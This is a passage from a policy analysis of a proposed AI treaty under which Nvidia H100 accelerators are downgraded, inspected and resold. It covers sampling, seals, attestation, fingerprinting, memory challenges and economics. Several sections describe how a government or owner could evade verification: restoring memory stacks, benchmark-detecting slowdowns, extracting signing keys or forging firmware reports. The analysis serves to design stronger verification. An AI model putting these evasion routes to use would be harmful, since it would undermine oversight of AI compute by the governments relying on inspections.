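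The circuits in an H100 are several generations smaller than those on the 28-nanometre chip. At the speed used to image that chip, one microscope would take three and a half years to photograph an H100 die, and the same software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Both figures are probably too low, because smaller circuits need finer pictures, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody has a non-destructive way to image a leading-edge chip, or a way to prove that two such chips are identical.

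Treaty inspectors would have an easier task than Puschner's second team in one respect. The treaty's annex would list which wires the converter cut and where, so inspectors would not have to search a whole chip for an unknown change. Photographing one square millimetre around those wires takes a day or two. The converter could also choose to cut thick wires in the die's upper layers, which are much easier to see than the finest ones.

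The look-alike cells are also a smaller worry for converted chips than for new ones, because an owner can't swap cells in a finished die and any laboratory repair leaves larger marks. A government with an advanced chip factory could build altered dies and pass them off as converted chips, but it would probably gain more by hiding them from inspectors.

### How many chips to examine

Destroying chips to check them makes sense only for a sample. Suppose a share f of the converted chips has secretly been restored and inspectors choose chips at random. Each chip they pick is clean with probability 1 − f, so n chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a chance c of finding at least one restored chip, they need:

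n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

To have 95 percent confidence of finding at least one bad chip, inspectors need to check a random sample of 299 chips if 1 percent are bad, or 2,995 if 0.1 percent are bad. At this confidence level, the sample size is about 3 divided by the fraction of chips that are bad.

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the share of bad chips and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Restoring 10,000 converted H100s would be enough to break the MIRI draft's training ban. If a government restored that many out of 900,000, or 1.1 percent, a sample of 269 would probably expose it. Out of 9 million, the same 10,000 would be only 0.11 percent, and inspectors would need to sample about 2,700. Destroying 300 chips would cost at most about $9.4 million at the 2025 price of an H100, a small fraction of the stock's value.

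The formula holds only if the test always recognises a restored chip. If it catches only half of them, inspectors must halve f, which doubles the sample. They also need a slower, more reliable test to recheck flagged chips, because a first test that wrongly flags one clean chip in 200 would flag one or two on average in a sample of 300.

Inspectors should spread their sample across many servers, because restored chips would probably sit together in whole servers. If 1 percent of servers had been restored, examining all eight chips in each of 38 servers would give inspectors about a 32 percent chance of finding a restored chip, because the 304 chips would amount to only 38 independent choices. Examining one chip from each of 300 servers would give them a 95 percent chance. Inspectors should also draw the sample from the register themselves, after they arrive, and reach each server before the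 owner has time to swap its chips.

Sampling cannot reliably catch a violation that needs only one bad chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single modified chip that leaks secrets from a whole protected cluster. Sampling works better for detecting a training run, because that needs thousands of restored chips.

### Seals, enclosures and return visits

A sample shows the state of the chips only on the day of the inspection. To cover the time between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre once and then install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. According to the MIRI draft's notes on verifying chip use, inspectors would likely need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, controls on the chips and in-person visits.

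Cameras show who approached a server, and seals show whether anyone opened it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show that someone has broken in, from tamper-responsive ones, which detect a break-in and disable the chip. Tamper-evident enclosures are probably simpler and faster to build, since they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do so undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators.

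Inspectors could put glitter glue over the screws that hold a converted H100's heatsink, and over the places where the memory stacks used to be. To fit new stacks, an owner would have to destroy both glitter patterns. The seals would not delay the owner, but they would let inspectors check for new stacks by comparing two photographs, which is easier than examining solder joints.

Maintenance is the main difficulty. Reuters' sources reported that each chip needs one repair every two to five years. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would need opening every 10 to 25 days, and a sealed server of eight chips two to four times a year. A seal on each chip would need replacing only when that chip failed, but a treaty body would have to apply 72 times as many seals as with one per rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips in each enclosure so that it can stay closed after a few failures.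 Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

An enclosure must also let up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip escape. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a very thin barrier between the chip and its cooler, or a larger one that air or liquid can pass through. Metal foam in the air holes could block any straight path for a tool.

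A government that has openly left a treaty will not care about a broken seal, so only a tamper-responsive enclosure would slow it down. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest US security rating for such enclosures, all built for cryptography. They judged that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

Frequent small visits are better than one large one because they can find restored chips sooner. Suppose a country restores 1 percent of its converted chips in January. Inspectors who examine 300 chips in a single visit in December have a 95 percent chance of finding a restored one, but by then the country has had eleven months to use them. If they examine 25 chips every month, they examine the same number over the year and have a better than even chance of finding a restored chip by the end of March. Unannounced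 dates would also make it harder for the owner to hide restored chips.

### Trade secrets

Close inspection can reveal how a company designs and makes its chips. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance to any scheme that opens leading chip designs or factories to a rival state, because companies and their governments treat these secrets as matters of national security. Destructive imaging is the most sensitive method because it produces a map of the circuits and, in the form that Puschner and colleagues tested, also needs the manufacturer's design file. Although that study was academic and used older chips, its public dataset includes only simplified design files, which show little more than the outline of each cell.

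Inspectors may not need the chip's design file. They could choose a few chips whose conversion both sides had watched, keep them in a jointly sealed store and compare later samples with them. This avoids sharing the design file, but inspectors could still photograph part of the die.

Arms inspectors have handled similar conflicts by limiting what they see. Harack and colleagues mention that nuclear inspectors sometimes weighed an object, measured its outside, or viewed it partly covered. An X-ray inspector could do much the same with a metal mask that leaves only the memory positions visible. A mask does not help with an invisible change on the die, because the inspector would have to see the circuits that the manufacturer most wants to hide.

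Inspection and secrecy conflict least when a downgrade removes whole parts. Commercial laboratories already buy Nvidia's accelerators, cut them open and sell the pictures, so an inspector who confirms that an H100 has two memory stacks instead of five learns almost nothing that competitors cannot already buy. Accelerators that a company builds for its own use and never sells would be harder to inspect, because outsiders may never have seen the package.

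## Testing performance and trusting a chip's own report

Firmware limits and fuses don't show up on an X-ray, so inspectors have to run the chip and time it. A timed test proves only a minimum speed, because the chip may be able to run faster than it did in the test. For example, multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), each 40,000 numbers on a side, takes about 1.3 × 10^14 operations. An unmodified H100 could finish in about 0.13 seconds. An H100 cut to 15 percent of its arithmetic speed would need about 0.9 seconds, but an unmodified H100 would take just as long if its firmware added a delay.

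Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The owner of a restored chip could similarly use software that recognises a treaty's published benchmark and slows the chip only while the benchmark runs.

### What a test can measure

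Inspectors can check the chip's answer without repeating the work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use an old shortcut. If A and B are the matrices and C is the chip's answer, the inspector picks a random column of numbers r and checks that:

A × (B × r) = C × r

For the matrices above, one check takes about 10 billion operations, which a laptop can handle. A wrong answer has at most a 50 percent chance of passing one round, so it has at most about a 3 percent chance of passing all five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used.

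Inspectors can measure memory size by filling the memory with random data and reading it back, memory bandwidth by timing large reads, and link speed by sending data between chips. Each result is a lower bound on what the chip can do. The table shows what could provide an upper bound.

| Property | Maximum rests on physics if | Maximum rests on settings if |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Someone has cut the circuits, or a fuse disconnects them directly | Firmware lowers the clock or switches off cores |
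| Memory size | Someone has removed the stacks | Firmware ignores some stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | Someone has removed the stacks | Firmware slows the memory |
| Link speed | Someone has removed the switch chips or cables | Software or firmware switches off the links |

A downgrade can impose some limits that are fixed and others that might be raised. An H100 with two memory stacks has 32 gigabytes of memory, and no program can give it more, but its bandwidth is less certain. The H100 runs each stack at 670 gigabytes per second, while stacks of that type can deliver up to 819, so the maximum for two stacks is nearer 1,640 gigabytes per second than the 1,340 that a test would show.

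A power meter owned by the inspectors would also help. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so a chip that supposedly runs at 15 percent of its arithmetic speed but draws 650 watts for weeks deserves a closer look. However, the meter would not detect a restored chip that its owner is saving for later, because it only measures power the chip is using now.

### Tests on chips bound for China

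The US rule of January 2026 makes exporters pay for tests of this kind. Before they ship H200s or similar chips to China, an independent laboratory must confirm at least the chips' TPP, total memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and amount of memory in the package. Exporters also declare peak power, but the Bureau of Industry and Security does not list it among the figures the laboratory must confirm.

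The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not belong to a Chinese company, hold a stake in any party to the sale, or earn anything from the export except its fee. It can test a sample of each batch, but it must choose the sample itself. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who used it must then find another.

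The rule requires the laboratory to confirm that each figure is "at or below" the one in the application. No benchmark can establish that, but this hardly matters here because the chips must already be on sale in the United States, where thousands of customers would notice if they ran faster than advertised. Nvidia also has little reason to understate the H200's performance, since its TPP is a quarter below the limit. AMD's MI325X is only 1 percent below the limit, a margin too small for an ordinary benchmark to resolve because programs rarely reach a chip's theoretical peak. To verify that margin, a laboratory would probably have to count the chip's arithmetic units and measure its clock speed.

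The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule sets no security test for the laboratory.

Verification was probably not the only purpose. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that finished H200s would otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China, and that sending them through an American laboratory lets the United States charge a 25 percent tariff. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff applies to certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States. It took effect on the same day as the rule.

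There is little evidence about how well the tests work. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). No laboratory seems to have published its results, and there is no public report of a failed batch.

The reported problems concern buyers and officials instead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes an investigation that found licensed buyers with empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. Accurate laboratory tests of every chip could still fail to reveal either problem.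 Tang and Tran also expect the licence conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

### When the tested party is the suspect

A treaty inspector is in a much weaker position than a laboratory testing chips for export. The exporter submits a standard product that, as far as anyone knows, has no hidden performance to unlock. The owner of a converted H100 has a chip that used to be six times faster, knows what inspectors will test, and keeps the chip for years afterwards. An export rule needs only one test before shipping, but a treaty would need tests for as long as the chips remained useful.

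Choosing a laboratory also becomes harder under a treaty. An American laboratory is suitable when the United States checks its own exporters, but China would not accept one as the judge of American chips. The treaty also could not let one member disqualify a laboratory without giving reasons, since that member could use the power to stop inspections. Governments would probably have to run the tests jointly.

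Inspectors can make a performance test more reliable by running the converted chip in their own server, where the owner's operating system and drivers cannot affect the result. Only the chip's firmware and fuses could then hide some of its performance.

They can also test the chips before conversion, when a minimum is exactly what they need to rule out dead ones.

### How attestation works

To find out which firmware a chip is running, an inspector can ask it for an attestation, a signed report on its identity and configuration:

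1. During manufacture, the maker stores a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone may see.
2. Each time the chip starts, built-in code calculates a hash of the firmware.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the random number and the hashes.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and compares the hashes with the maker's list for approved firmware.

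If Nvidia signed a firmware version that capped an H100 at 15 percent of its arithmetic speed, a valid report with that version's hash would be good evidence that the cap was in force when the chip started. Nvidia could also write firmware that counted the active cores, memory stacks and links and put the totals in the report.

Nvidia offers attestation on the H100 and later chips as part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that protects customers' data from whoever runs the server. The attestation reports cover the chip's identity and its firmware and driver versions. They don't appear to list arithmetic speed or which memory stacks work, so an inspector would have to infer a downgrade from the firmware version. Tang and Tran say Nvidia also has software that can show which country a chip is in, though apparently only for Blackwell chips.

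The H100 also counts its own operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power use. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Monfared and colleagues warn that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

A report describes the chip only as it was when it last started. The owner could restart it with different firmware the next day, so inspectors would want reports at unpredictable times. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that nobody should be able to disable or undermine Secure Boot without leaving evidence. Unless the chip can fully resist tampering, meeting that condition also requires random physical inspections.

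### Stolen keys and distrusted makers

Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false reports. In October 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on trusted hardware in Intel and AMD server processors. Each attack used a small device placed between the processor and its memory, and the equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. Two of the attacks recovered keys used to sign reports.

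The attacks are only indirect evidence about an H100's own key, because an H100's memory is sealed inside the package, while server memory sits on plug-in modules whose wires an attacker can reach. Still, Monfared and colleagues point out that Nvidia does not claim Confidential Computing withstands advanced physical attacks. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest that laboratories could extract keys with focused ion beams or laser-scanning microscopes. Each chip has its own key, so the owner would have to repeat the work for every chip it wanted to impersonate.

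Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical differences instead. Their program makes the chip's cores race to increase a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect which core does so first. The inspector sends a random starting number and compares the resulting pattern with those recorded earlier. In a test with 24 H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

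Results from 24 chips may not hold for a million, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the patterns survive ageing, transport or changes in temperature. The method is also poor at showing where a chip is, though this doesn't matter when inspectors are standing beside it. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who sped it up by 1 percent would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back.

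Fingerprints don't protect against a government ordering a chipmaker to sign unlocked firmware that still reports the approved version. This risk is greatest when the chips are in the chipmaker's own country. Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia chips in the United States would rely on a company that Washington can give orders to, and American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei chips in China. American inspectors checking Nvidia chips in China would rely on an American company, which is unlikely to help Beijing cheat.

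*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor in with each accelerator to sign its reports. Both governments would rely on this processor, whose plans and code anyone could examine. This would require new hardware and a supply chain that both sides could watch. For existing chips, Nvidia could perhaps let foreign engineers read the source code of the downgrade firmware and watch the company build the final version, though it would probably resist because it keeps its firmware secret.

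*SAGE* (2022) describes a way to verify a chip without the maker's key. A checksum program keeps the chip's arithmetic pipelines full, even during the 250 to 500 clock cycles it takes to fetch data from memory. If the owner adds hidden instructions to alter the result, it should arrive late. But the inspector has to know the chip's true top speed, because a chip whose owner has secretly lifted a clock cap could use the extra cycles to run the hidden instructions and still return the result on time.

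### Memory challenges

In a memory challenge, an inspector fills a chip's declared memory with random data, which the owner cannot compress, and later checks that the data is still there. In the version Monfared and colleagues built, the inspector waits a random time, up to two minutes in their tests, then sends a new random number. The chip must combine this number with the stored data in a calculation that accesses the memory in an unpredictable order, and send back a short result.

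The owner might move the data to the server's ordinary memory and use the chip's memory for something else. Timing exposes this, because the data then has to return over a slow connection. The delay is roughly:

delay = amount of data ÷ speed of the slower connection

A converted H100 with two memory stacks can read its 32 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds. Fetching the same amount of data from the server at 64 gigabytes per second takes half a second, and the difference is easy to detect even over a network.

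A correct and prompt answer proves that the chip has at least 32 gigabytes and that the random data occupied them. It doesn't rule out more memory. Inspectors can set a maximum only if they know what is physically in the package:

hidden memory ≤ physical capacity − data returned

If an X-ray has shown only two 16-gigabyte stacks, a 32-gigabyte challenge leaves almost no memory for hidden data. If the converter left the other three stacks in place and only switched them off, up to 48 gigabytes could hold a model during the test.

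Tests of arithmetic have the same limit. Monfared and colleagues ran puzzles on an older Nvidia chip while it was running a language model. The answers slowed down, and a model that took up 9 gigabytes slowed them more than one that took up 2. Puzzles can therefore reveal undeclared work that competes for the same circuits, but a restored chip could do undeclared work on cores the inspector believed were off.

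Inspectors also need to know which individual chip produced an answer. Monfared and colleagues use small rounding differences to identify the model of chip, but their method cannot tell two H100s apart. Under a treaty, an H100 that was still downgraded could therefore answer in place of one that had been restored.

Similar methods can show that a chip's memory has been overwritten, which would reassure inspectors looking for a forbidden model and owners worried about what inspectors leave behind. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several. Three have a formal proof, limit an attacker's chance of success and can work when the device might get outside help, but they cannot guarantee that nearly all of the memory was erased. Another, DFKP, proves full erasure but lacks at least one of those three features. Outside help is mainly a worry in a running data centre,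 because on a test bench inspectors can disconnect the chip from everything except their own equipment.

### One H100 from arrival to return visit

In this hypothetical example, an H100 is to lose three of its five memory stacks and 85 percent of its arithmetic speed. The example assumes that Nvidia has signed firmware that works with two stacks and enforces the lower speed.

When the chip arrives, inspectors check its serial number and put it in their own server. They ask for an attestation, run the matrix test and fill the memory. The chip should finish the matrix test in about 0.13 seconds and hold close to 80 gigabytes. These checks establish that the owner is giving up a working chip.

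Technicians remove and destroy three stacks in front of the inspectors, and an X-ray confirms that two remain. The technicians then install the new firmware and raise the minimum version.

Back in the test server, the chip sends a second attestation with the new firmware's hash. It returns about 32 gigabytes of data in the memory challenge and takes about 0.9 seconds for the matrix test. The matrix result confirms that the owner has kept the promised 15 percent of performance, but doesn't show the chip's true maximum. The inspectors record the chip's fingerprint only now, because slowing the chip or switching off cores might change it. They seal the heatsink with glitter glue, photograph it and return the chip.

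Months later, the chip comes up in a random sample. Inspectors compare the seal with the photograph, move the chip to their own server and repeat the attestation, fingerprint and memory challenge. Neither government should be able to choose the random numbers alone. Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols to prevent this in their network taps. In a simple version, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal them, and the sum seeds the random numbers.

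| What the owner might try | What should expose it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand in a dead chip | Speed and memory tests on arrival | Very little |
| Fit new memory stacks | Broken seal, then an X-ray | The owner may not care after leaving the treaty |
| Load firmware without the cap | Attestation | The owner can reload the approved version before a visit |
| Present a converted chip in place of a restored one | Seal and fingerprint | Nobody has tested fingerprints on thousands of chips |
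| Extract the key and sign false reports | Seal and fingerprint | The same |
| Have the maker sign firmware that hides a lifted cap | Perhaps a power meter during ordinary work | No test on the bench would show it |

The tests would not slow conversion much. If a full set takes ten minutes and a server tests eight chips at once, one server can test 1,000 chips in about 21 hours. A line converting 1,000 chips a day would need two servers, one to test chips on arrival and one to test them after conversion.

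Either government can check for itself that the memory is missing, but the cap on arithmetic speed depends on Nvidia's word. American inspectors could therefore reasonably count a chip in China at its capped speed, while Chinese inspectors might count the same chip in an American data centre at its full speed.

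## What a downgraded chip is still worth

Converting a chip makes economic sense only if the chip then earns more than it costs to convert and inspect. A chip is worth running as long as its yearly income exceeds its yearly electricity and hosting costs. The purchase price does not affect that decision, because shutting the chip down does not recover it.

### The running cost of an H100

An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other overhead add about 30 percent. Over a full year it uses:

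0.7 kilowatts × 1.3 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8,000 kilowatt-hours

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity costs about $640 a year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts hosting at $0.36 an hour for an A100, or about $3,150 a year. If hosting an H100 costs the same, running one costs about $3,800 a year, including electricity.

In mid-October, renters paid an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If an owner can rent out a chip 70 percent of the time, as Zeoli assumes, an unmodified H100 would bring in about $16,800 a year at $2.74 an hour and leave $13,000 after running costs.

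A downgraded H100 is therefore worth running if it keeps more than about 23 percent of its income. The threshold may be higher, because hosting companies usually charge by the kilowatt and an H100 draws 1.75 times as much power as an A100. If the hosting fee rose in proportion, the H100 would cost about $6,200 a year to run and the threshold would be 37 percent.

### What each downgrade leaves

The table applies the losses estimated earlier for each downgrade to the $16,800. It assumes that rent falls in proportion to output.

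| Change to an H100 | Kind of work | Output kept | Yearly income | Left after $3,800 running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | All | $16,800 | $13,000 |
| NVLink removed | Models that fit on one chip | Nearly all | about $16,800 | about $13,000 |
| NVLink removed | Large mixture-of-experts models | At least 43% | $7,200 | $3,400 |
| Three of five memory stacks removed | A small model with many users | 25% | $4,200 | $400 |
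| Arithmetic cut to 15% | Writing answers for one user at a time | Nearly all | up to $16,800 | up to $13,000 |
| Arithmetic cut to 15% | Training, or reading long prompts | 15% | $2,500 | −$1,300 |

The 43 percent comes from Nvidia's tests of newer racks, so it is only a rough guide to the H100.

An H100 that lost three memory stacks and 85 percent of its arithmetic speed, like the example in the previous section, would earn barely more than it costs to run. But slower chips draw less power. If the draw fell to 250 watts and the hosting fee fell with it, running the chip would cost about $2,200 a year, and it might make a yearly profit of between $300 and $2,000.

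Rental prices for weaker products are one check on these estimates. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the October prices of Massed Compute, a cloud rental company. The plug-in A100 cost $1.35 an hour, and the version for servers with NVSwitch links cost $1.38. This 2 percent gap is weak evidence about the value of the links, because people who rent a single chip don't use them.

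Cards without HBM or NVLink still rented for a substantial fraction of the H100's price. The RTX Pro 6000, which has 96 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, cost $2.19 an hour, 80 percent of Massed Compute's H100 price of $2.73. The L40S, an older data-centre card with 48 gigabytes, cost $0.97. An H100 with two memory stacks has less memory than an L40S but reads it faster, so it might rent for a similar price. It would then earn about $5,950 a year, or $2,150 after costs, which is five times the estimate in the table.

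The A800, the export version of the A100 with slower links, is also rented out. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed two A800 offers at about $0.47 an hour. The cheapest plug-in A100 on the same marketplace cost $0.53 that day, but two offers are too few to establish a discount.

Demand for the H20 was much larger. The order that IFP described in 2025 was for 1.3 million chips at $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. That is roughly 40 percent of the price of an H100 for 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. Buyers were paying for the memory, but they also had few legal alternatives. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) notes that Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, an older chip, after Washington agreed to allow their sale. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports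 that by November even the weaker cards that comply with US rules were running short there. A treaty that limited full-strength chips everywhere would put buyers in other countries in a similar position, which would raise the price of converted chips.

### How older chips have held their value

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. Zeoli reports that short-notice rents had fallen to $3.60 by early 2025, and that one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. Until then, prices fitted the usual expectation that each new generation of chips makes the last one nearly worthless.

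Then a shortage reversed the trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that one-year H100 contracts had risen to $2.35 by March. Some customers renewed at the rate they had signed two or three years before. The firm attributes the shortage to coding agents, image and video generation, and higher component prices that led some operators to delay new servers. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest because it arranges rentals and sells price data, but other indices moved the same way. Sternstein's *Charts of the Week* (2026) found that every type of accelerator in one set of indices cost more to rent in October than in January. Rents were 9 to 143 percent above a straight-line decline to zero over six years, although A100 and H100 rents had been below that line for most of their history.

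Rents for the oldest cards fell despite the shortage. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median advertised rent for cards dating from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older cards fell from $1.77 to $1.06 (Sarı, 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*).

Resale prices are harder to establish because few sales are public. Barkr's resale index was 18 percent higher in March 2026 than in July 2024, although H100 rents had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reports refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s offered at about $7,800, while one online commenter put used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. These are asking prices, and they vary with condition. According to Hashrate Index, refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones.

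Cloud companies now spread the cost of their servers over five or six years instead of three or four, according to Cooper (2026) in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Amazon went back from six years to five for some equipment in early 2025, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta moved to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry claims that such estimates of server life will understate the industry's costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper finds the estimates reasonable, since companies can have different plans for similar machines.

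The chips outlast both estimates. Google's cloud service retired Nvidia's P100 in September after nine years, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli also cites records from NCSA, an American supercomputing centre that replaced only six of its 1,056 A100s and H100s. The annual replacement rates were 0.36 percent for A100s and 0.82 percent for H100s, although the H100 figure is based on about two failures in 146 days.

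These rates conflict with the repair shops' figure of one repair every two to five years, perhaps because smuggled chips are used in harsher conditions and because many repairs don't involve replacing a card. If the supercomputing centre's rate is more typical, inspectors would have to open a sealed 72-chip rack for a dead accelerator about once every 20 months. A ban on repairs would also remove less than 1 percent of converted chips a year, instead of a fifth to a half.

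### Power and newer generations

Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Dividing each chip's 16-bit speed by its maximum power gives about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt for the A100, 1.4 for the H100 and 2.1 for the Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks. Electricity costs only about 4 percent of what an H100 earns in rent, so an owner would not switch one off for the efficiency gain alone.

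A chip's power use matters more when a site has no power to spare. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip that draws about 1,000 watts, at $9.52 an hour. With the same overhead, a B200 brings in about $7.30 per kilowatt-hour, against $3.00 for an H100. An owner short of power would therefore replace H100s, starting with the downgraded ones. A treaty that removed many chips from service would ease this pressure by freeing power and floor space.

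The advantage of newer chips also depends on the model. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the hardware rental needed to produce a million tokens with gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, costs $0.12 on an A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200, if every chip is fully used. For a conventional 70-billion-weight model, the A100 and H100 cost about the same and the B200 was clearly cheaper. The A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b come from different software setups, so the A100's lead is uncertain, but they suggest that a weaker chip can compete on suitable work if its rent is low enough.

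### Banned servers and the reward for restoring chips

Scarcity also raises the price of chips that buyers are not supposed to have. Nvidia's B300 servers, which hold eight Blackwell accelerators, cost about $550,000 from the factory. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports quotes in Shenzhen of 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April and more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million, in October. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices in late November of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

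Many of these offers are not real. Caijing's reporter followed a broker who spent about two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One evening he found forty or fifty people waiting outside a hotel for an owner of the servers, and everyone he asked was another middleman. Quoted prices are therefore unreliable evidence of what buyers pay, though quotes from several sources rose together.

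Restrictions can also lower prices elsewhere. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes sellers offering thousands of B300s after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, where the chips had been meant to go. Rents in Asia also dipped.

Under a conversion treaty, anyone who undid a downgrade would gain the difference in price between a converted chip and a full-strength one. Scarcity makes converted chips worth keeping, but it also raises the price of restored ones. A B300 server priced at $3.4 million works out to $425,000 per chip, about $356,000 more than at the factory. Workshops in Shenzhen charged $1,400 to $2,800 to repair an accelerator in 2025. Even a far smaller markup would therefore pay for restoration wherever workshops could do it, and would attract thieves and smugglers as well as governments.

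### Which work suits which chip

| Downgraded form | Suitable work | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two memory stacks, full arithmetic speed | Small models, simulations that fit in 32 gigabytes, teaching | Large models |
| Slow arithmetic, full memory | Answering a few users at a time with mid-sized models | Training, simulation, long prompts |
| No NVLink | Anything that fits on one chip, including simulation and small models | Models spread over many chips |
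| Capped network between groups | Serving text to users | Simulations spread over many servers; images and video under a tight cap |

Teaching needs little computing power from each chip. Administrators can split an unmodified Nvidia H100 into as many as seven small accelerators, so one chip could serve a class. Students learning to program accelerators would hardly notice missing links between chips, but universities could use only a small part of a surplus of hundreds of thousands of chips.

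Most data-centre accelerators are poorly suited to graphics. The H100 lacks the ray-tracing circuits of gaming cards, and only a few of its cores can do conventional graphics rendering. Downgraded gaming and workstation cards would be better suited, since a card with slow AI arithmetic can still run games well, as the RTX 5090 D does.

Scientific simulation often depends on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers hardly use, so chips converted for simulation should keep it. If Nvidia could permanently disable an H100's lower-precision arithmetic and leave its 64-bit speed at 34 trillion operations per second, the chip's TPP would fall to 34 × 64 = 2,176, about 14 percent of the original. The chip could still run neural networks in 64-bit arithmetic, but at about 3 percent of its normal 16-bit speed. Some governments might object because these chips would still be useful for simulating weapons.

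Ornn lists long-running agents, large batches of tests and reinforcement learning as work that suits old chips because it can tolerate delay. Some of the best-paid work for converted chips may therefore be work that a treaty to slow AI development is meant to stop.

### Obsolescence

A100 rents have fallen by about 18 percent a year since 2020. If H100 rents did the same and running costs stayed at $3,800, a chip would earn the following before its income no longer covered those costs:

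| Starting point | Years worth running | Total left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, $16,800 in the first year | 8 | about $44,000 |
| NVLink removed, large models, $7,200 | 4 | about $6,700 |
| Two memory stacks, at the L40S's rent, $5,950 | 3 | about $3,400 |
| Two memory stacks, at a quarter of the H100's income, $4,200 | 1 | about $400 |

Running costs don't fall with output, so a chip that loses three quarters of its income can lose nearly all of its value.

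A glut would lower these figures. Conversion would release hundreds of thousands of chips suited to the same limited range of work, and their owners would have to compete on price. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre CITP, compares used accelerators with used Teslas, whose prices fell 25 to 30 percent a year after the company cut the price of new cars.

Ageing also makes a reversal less dangerous, because a restored H100 adds less to a government's computing power when newer chips are several times faster. But this is reassuring only if the treaty also limits new production, since otherwise a government can build faster chips and has no need to restore old ones. If production stops altogether, no newer chips replace the H100, so it may keep its rental value and remain dangerous to restore for as long as the hardware lasts.

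Some of the danger does not decrease as the chips age. Someone with ten thousand restored H100s could break the MIRI draft's training ban as quickly in 2032 as in 2026, and better training methods would let them produce a stronger model with the same number of operations.

### When shredding is cheaper

Nobody seems to have published the cost of converting or inspecting accelerators under a treaty, but figures from earlier sections allow a rough estimate. Removing memory stacks is about as delicate as the work of the Shenzhen repair shops, so the middle of their price range, $2,100, is a reasonable guess for the cost of converting each chip. Two hours of an inspector's time at $100 an hour would add $200. Destroying a sample of 300 chips out of 900,000 would add about $10 per chip.

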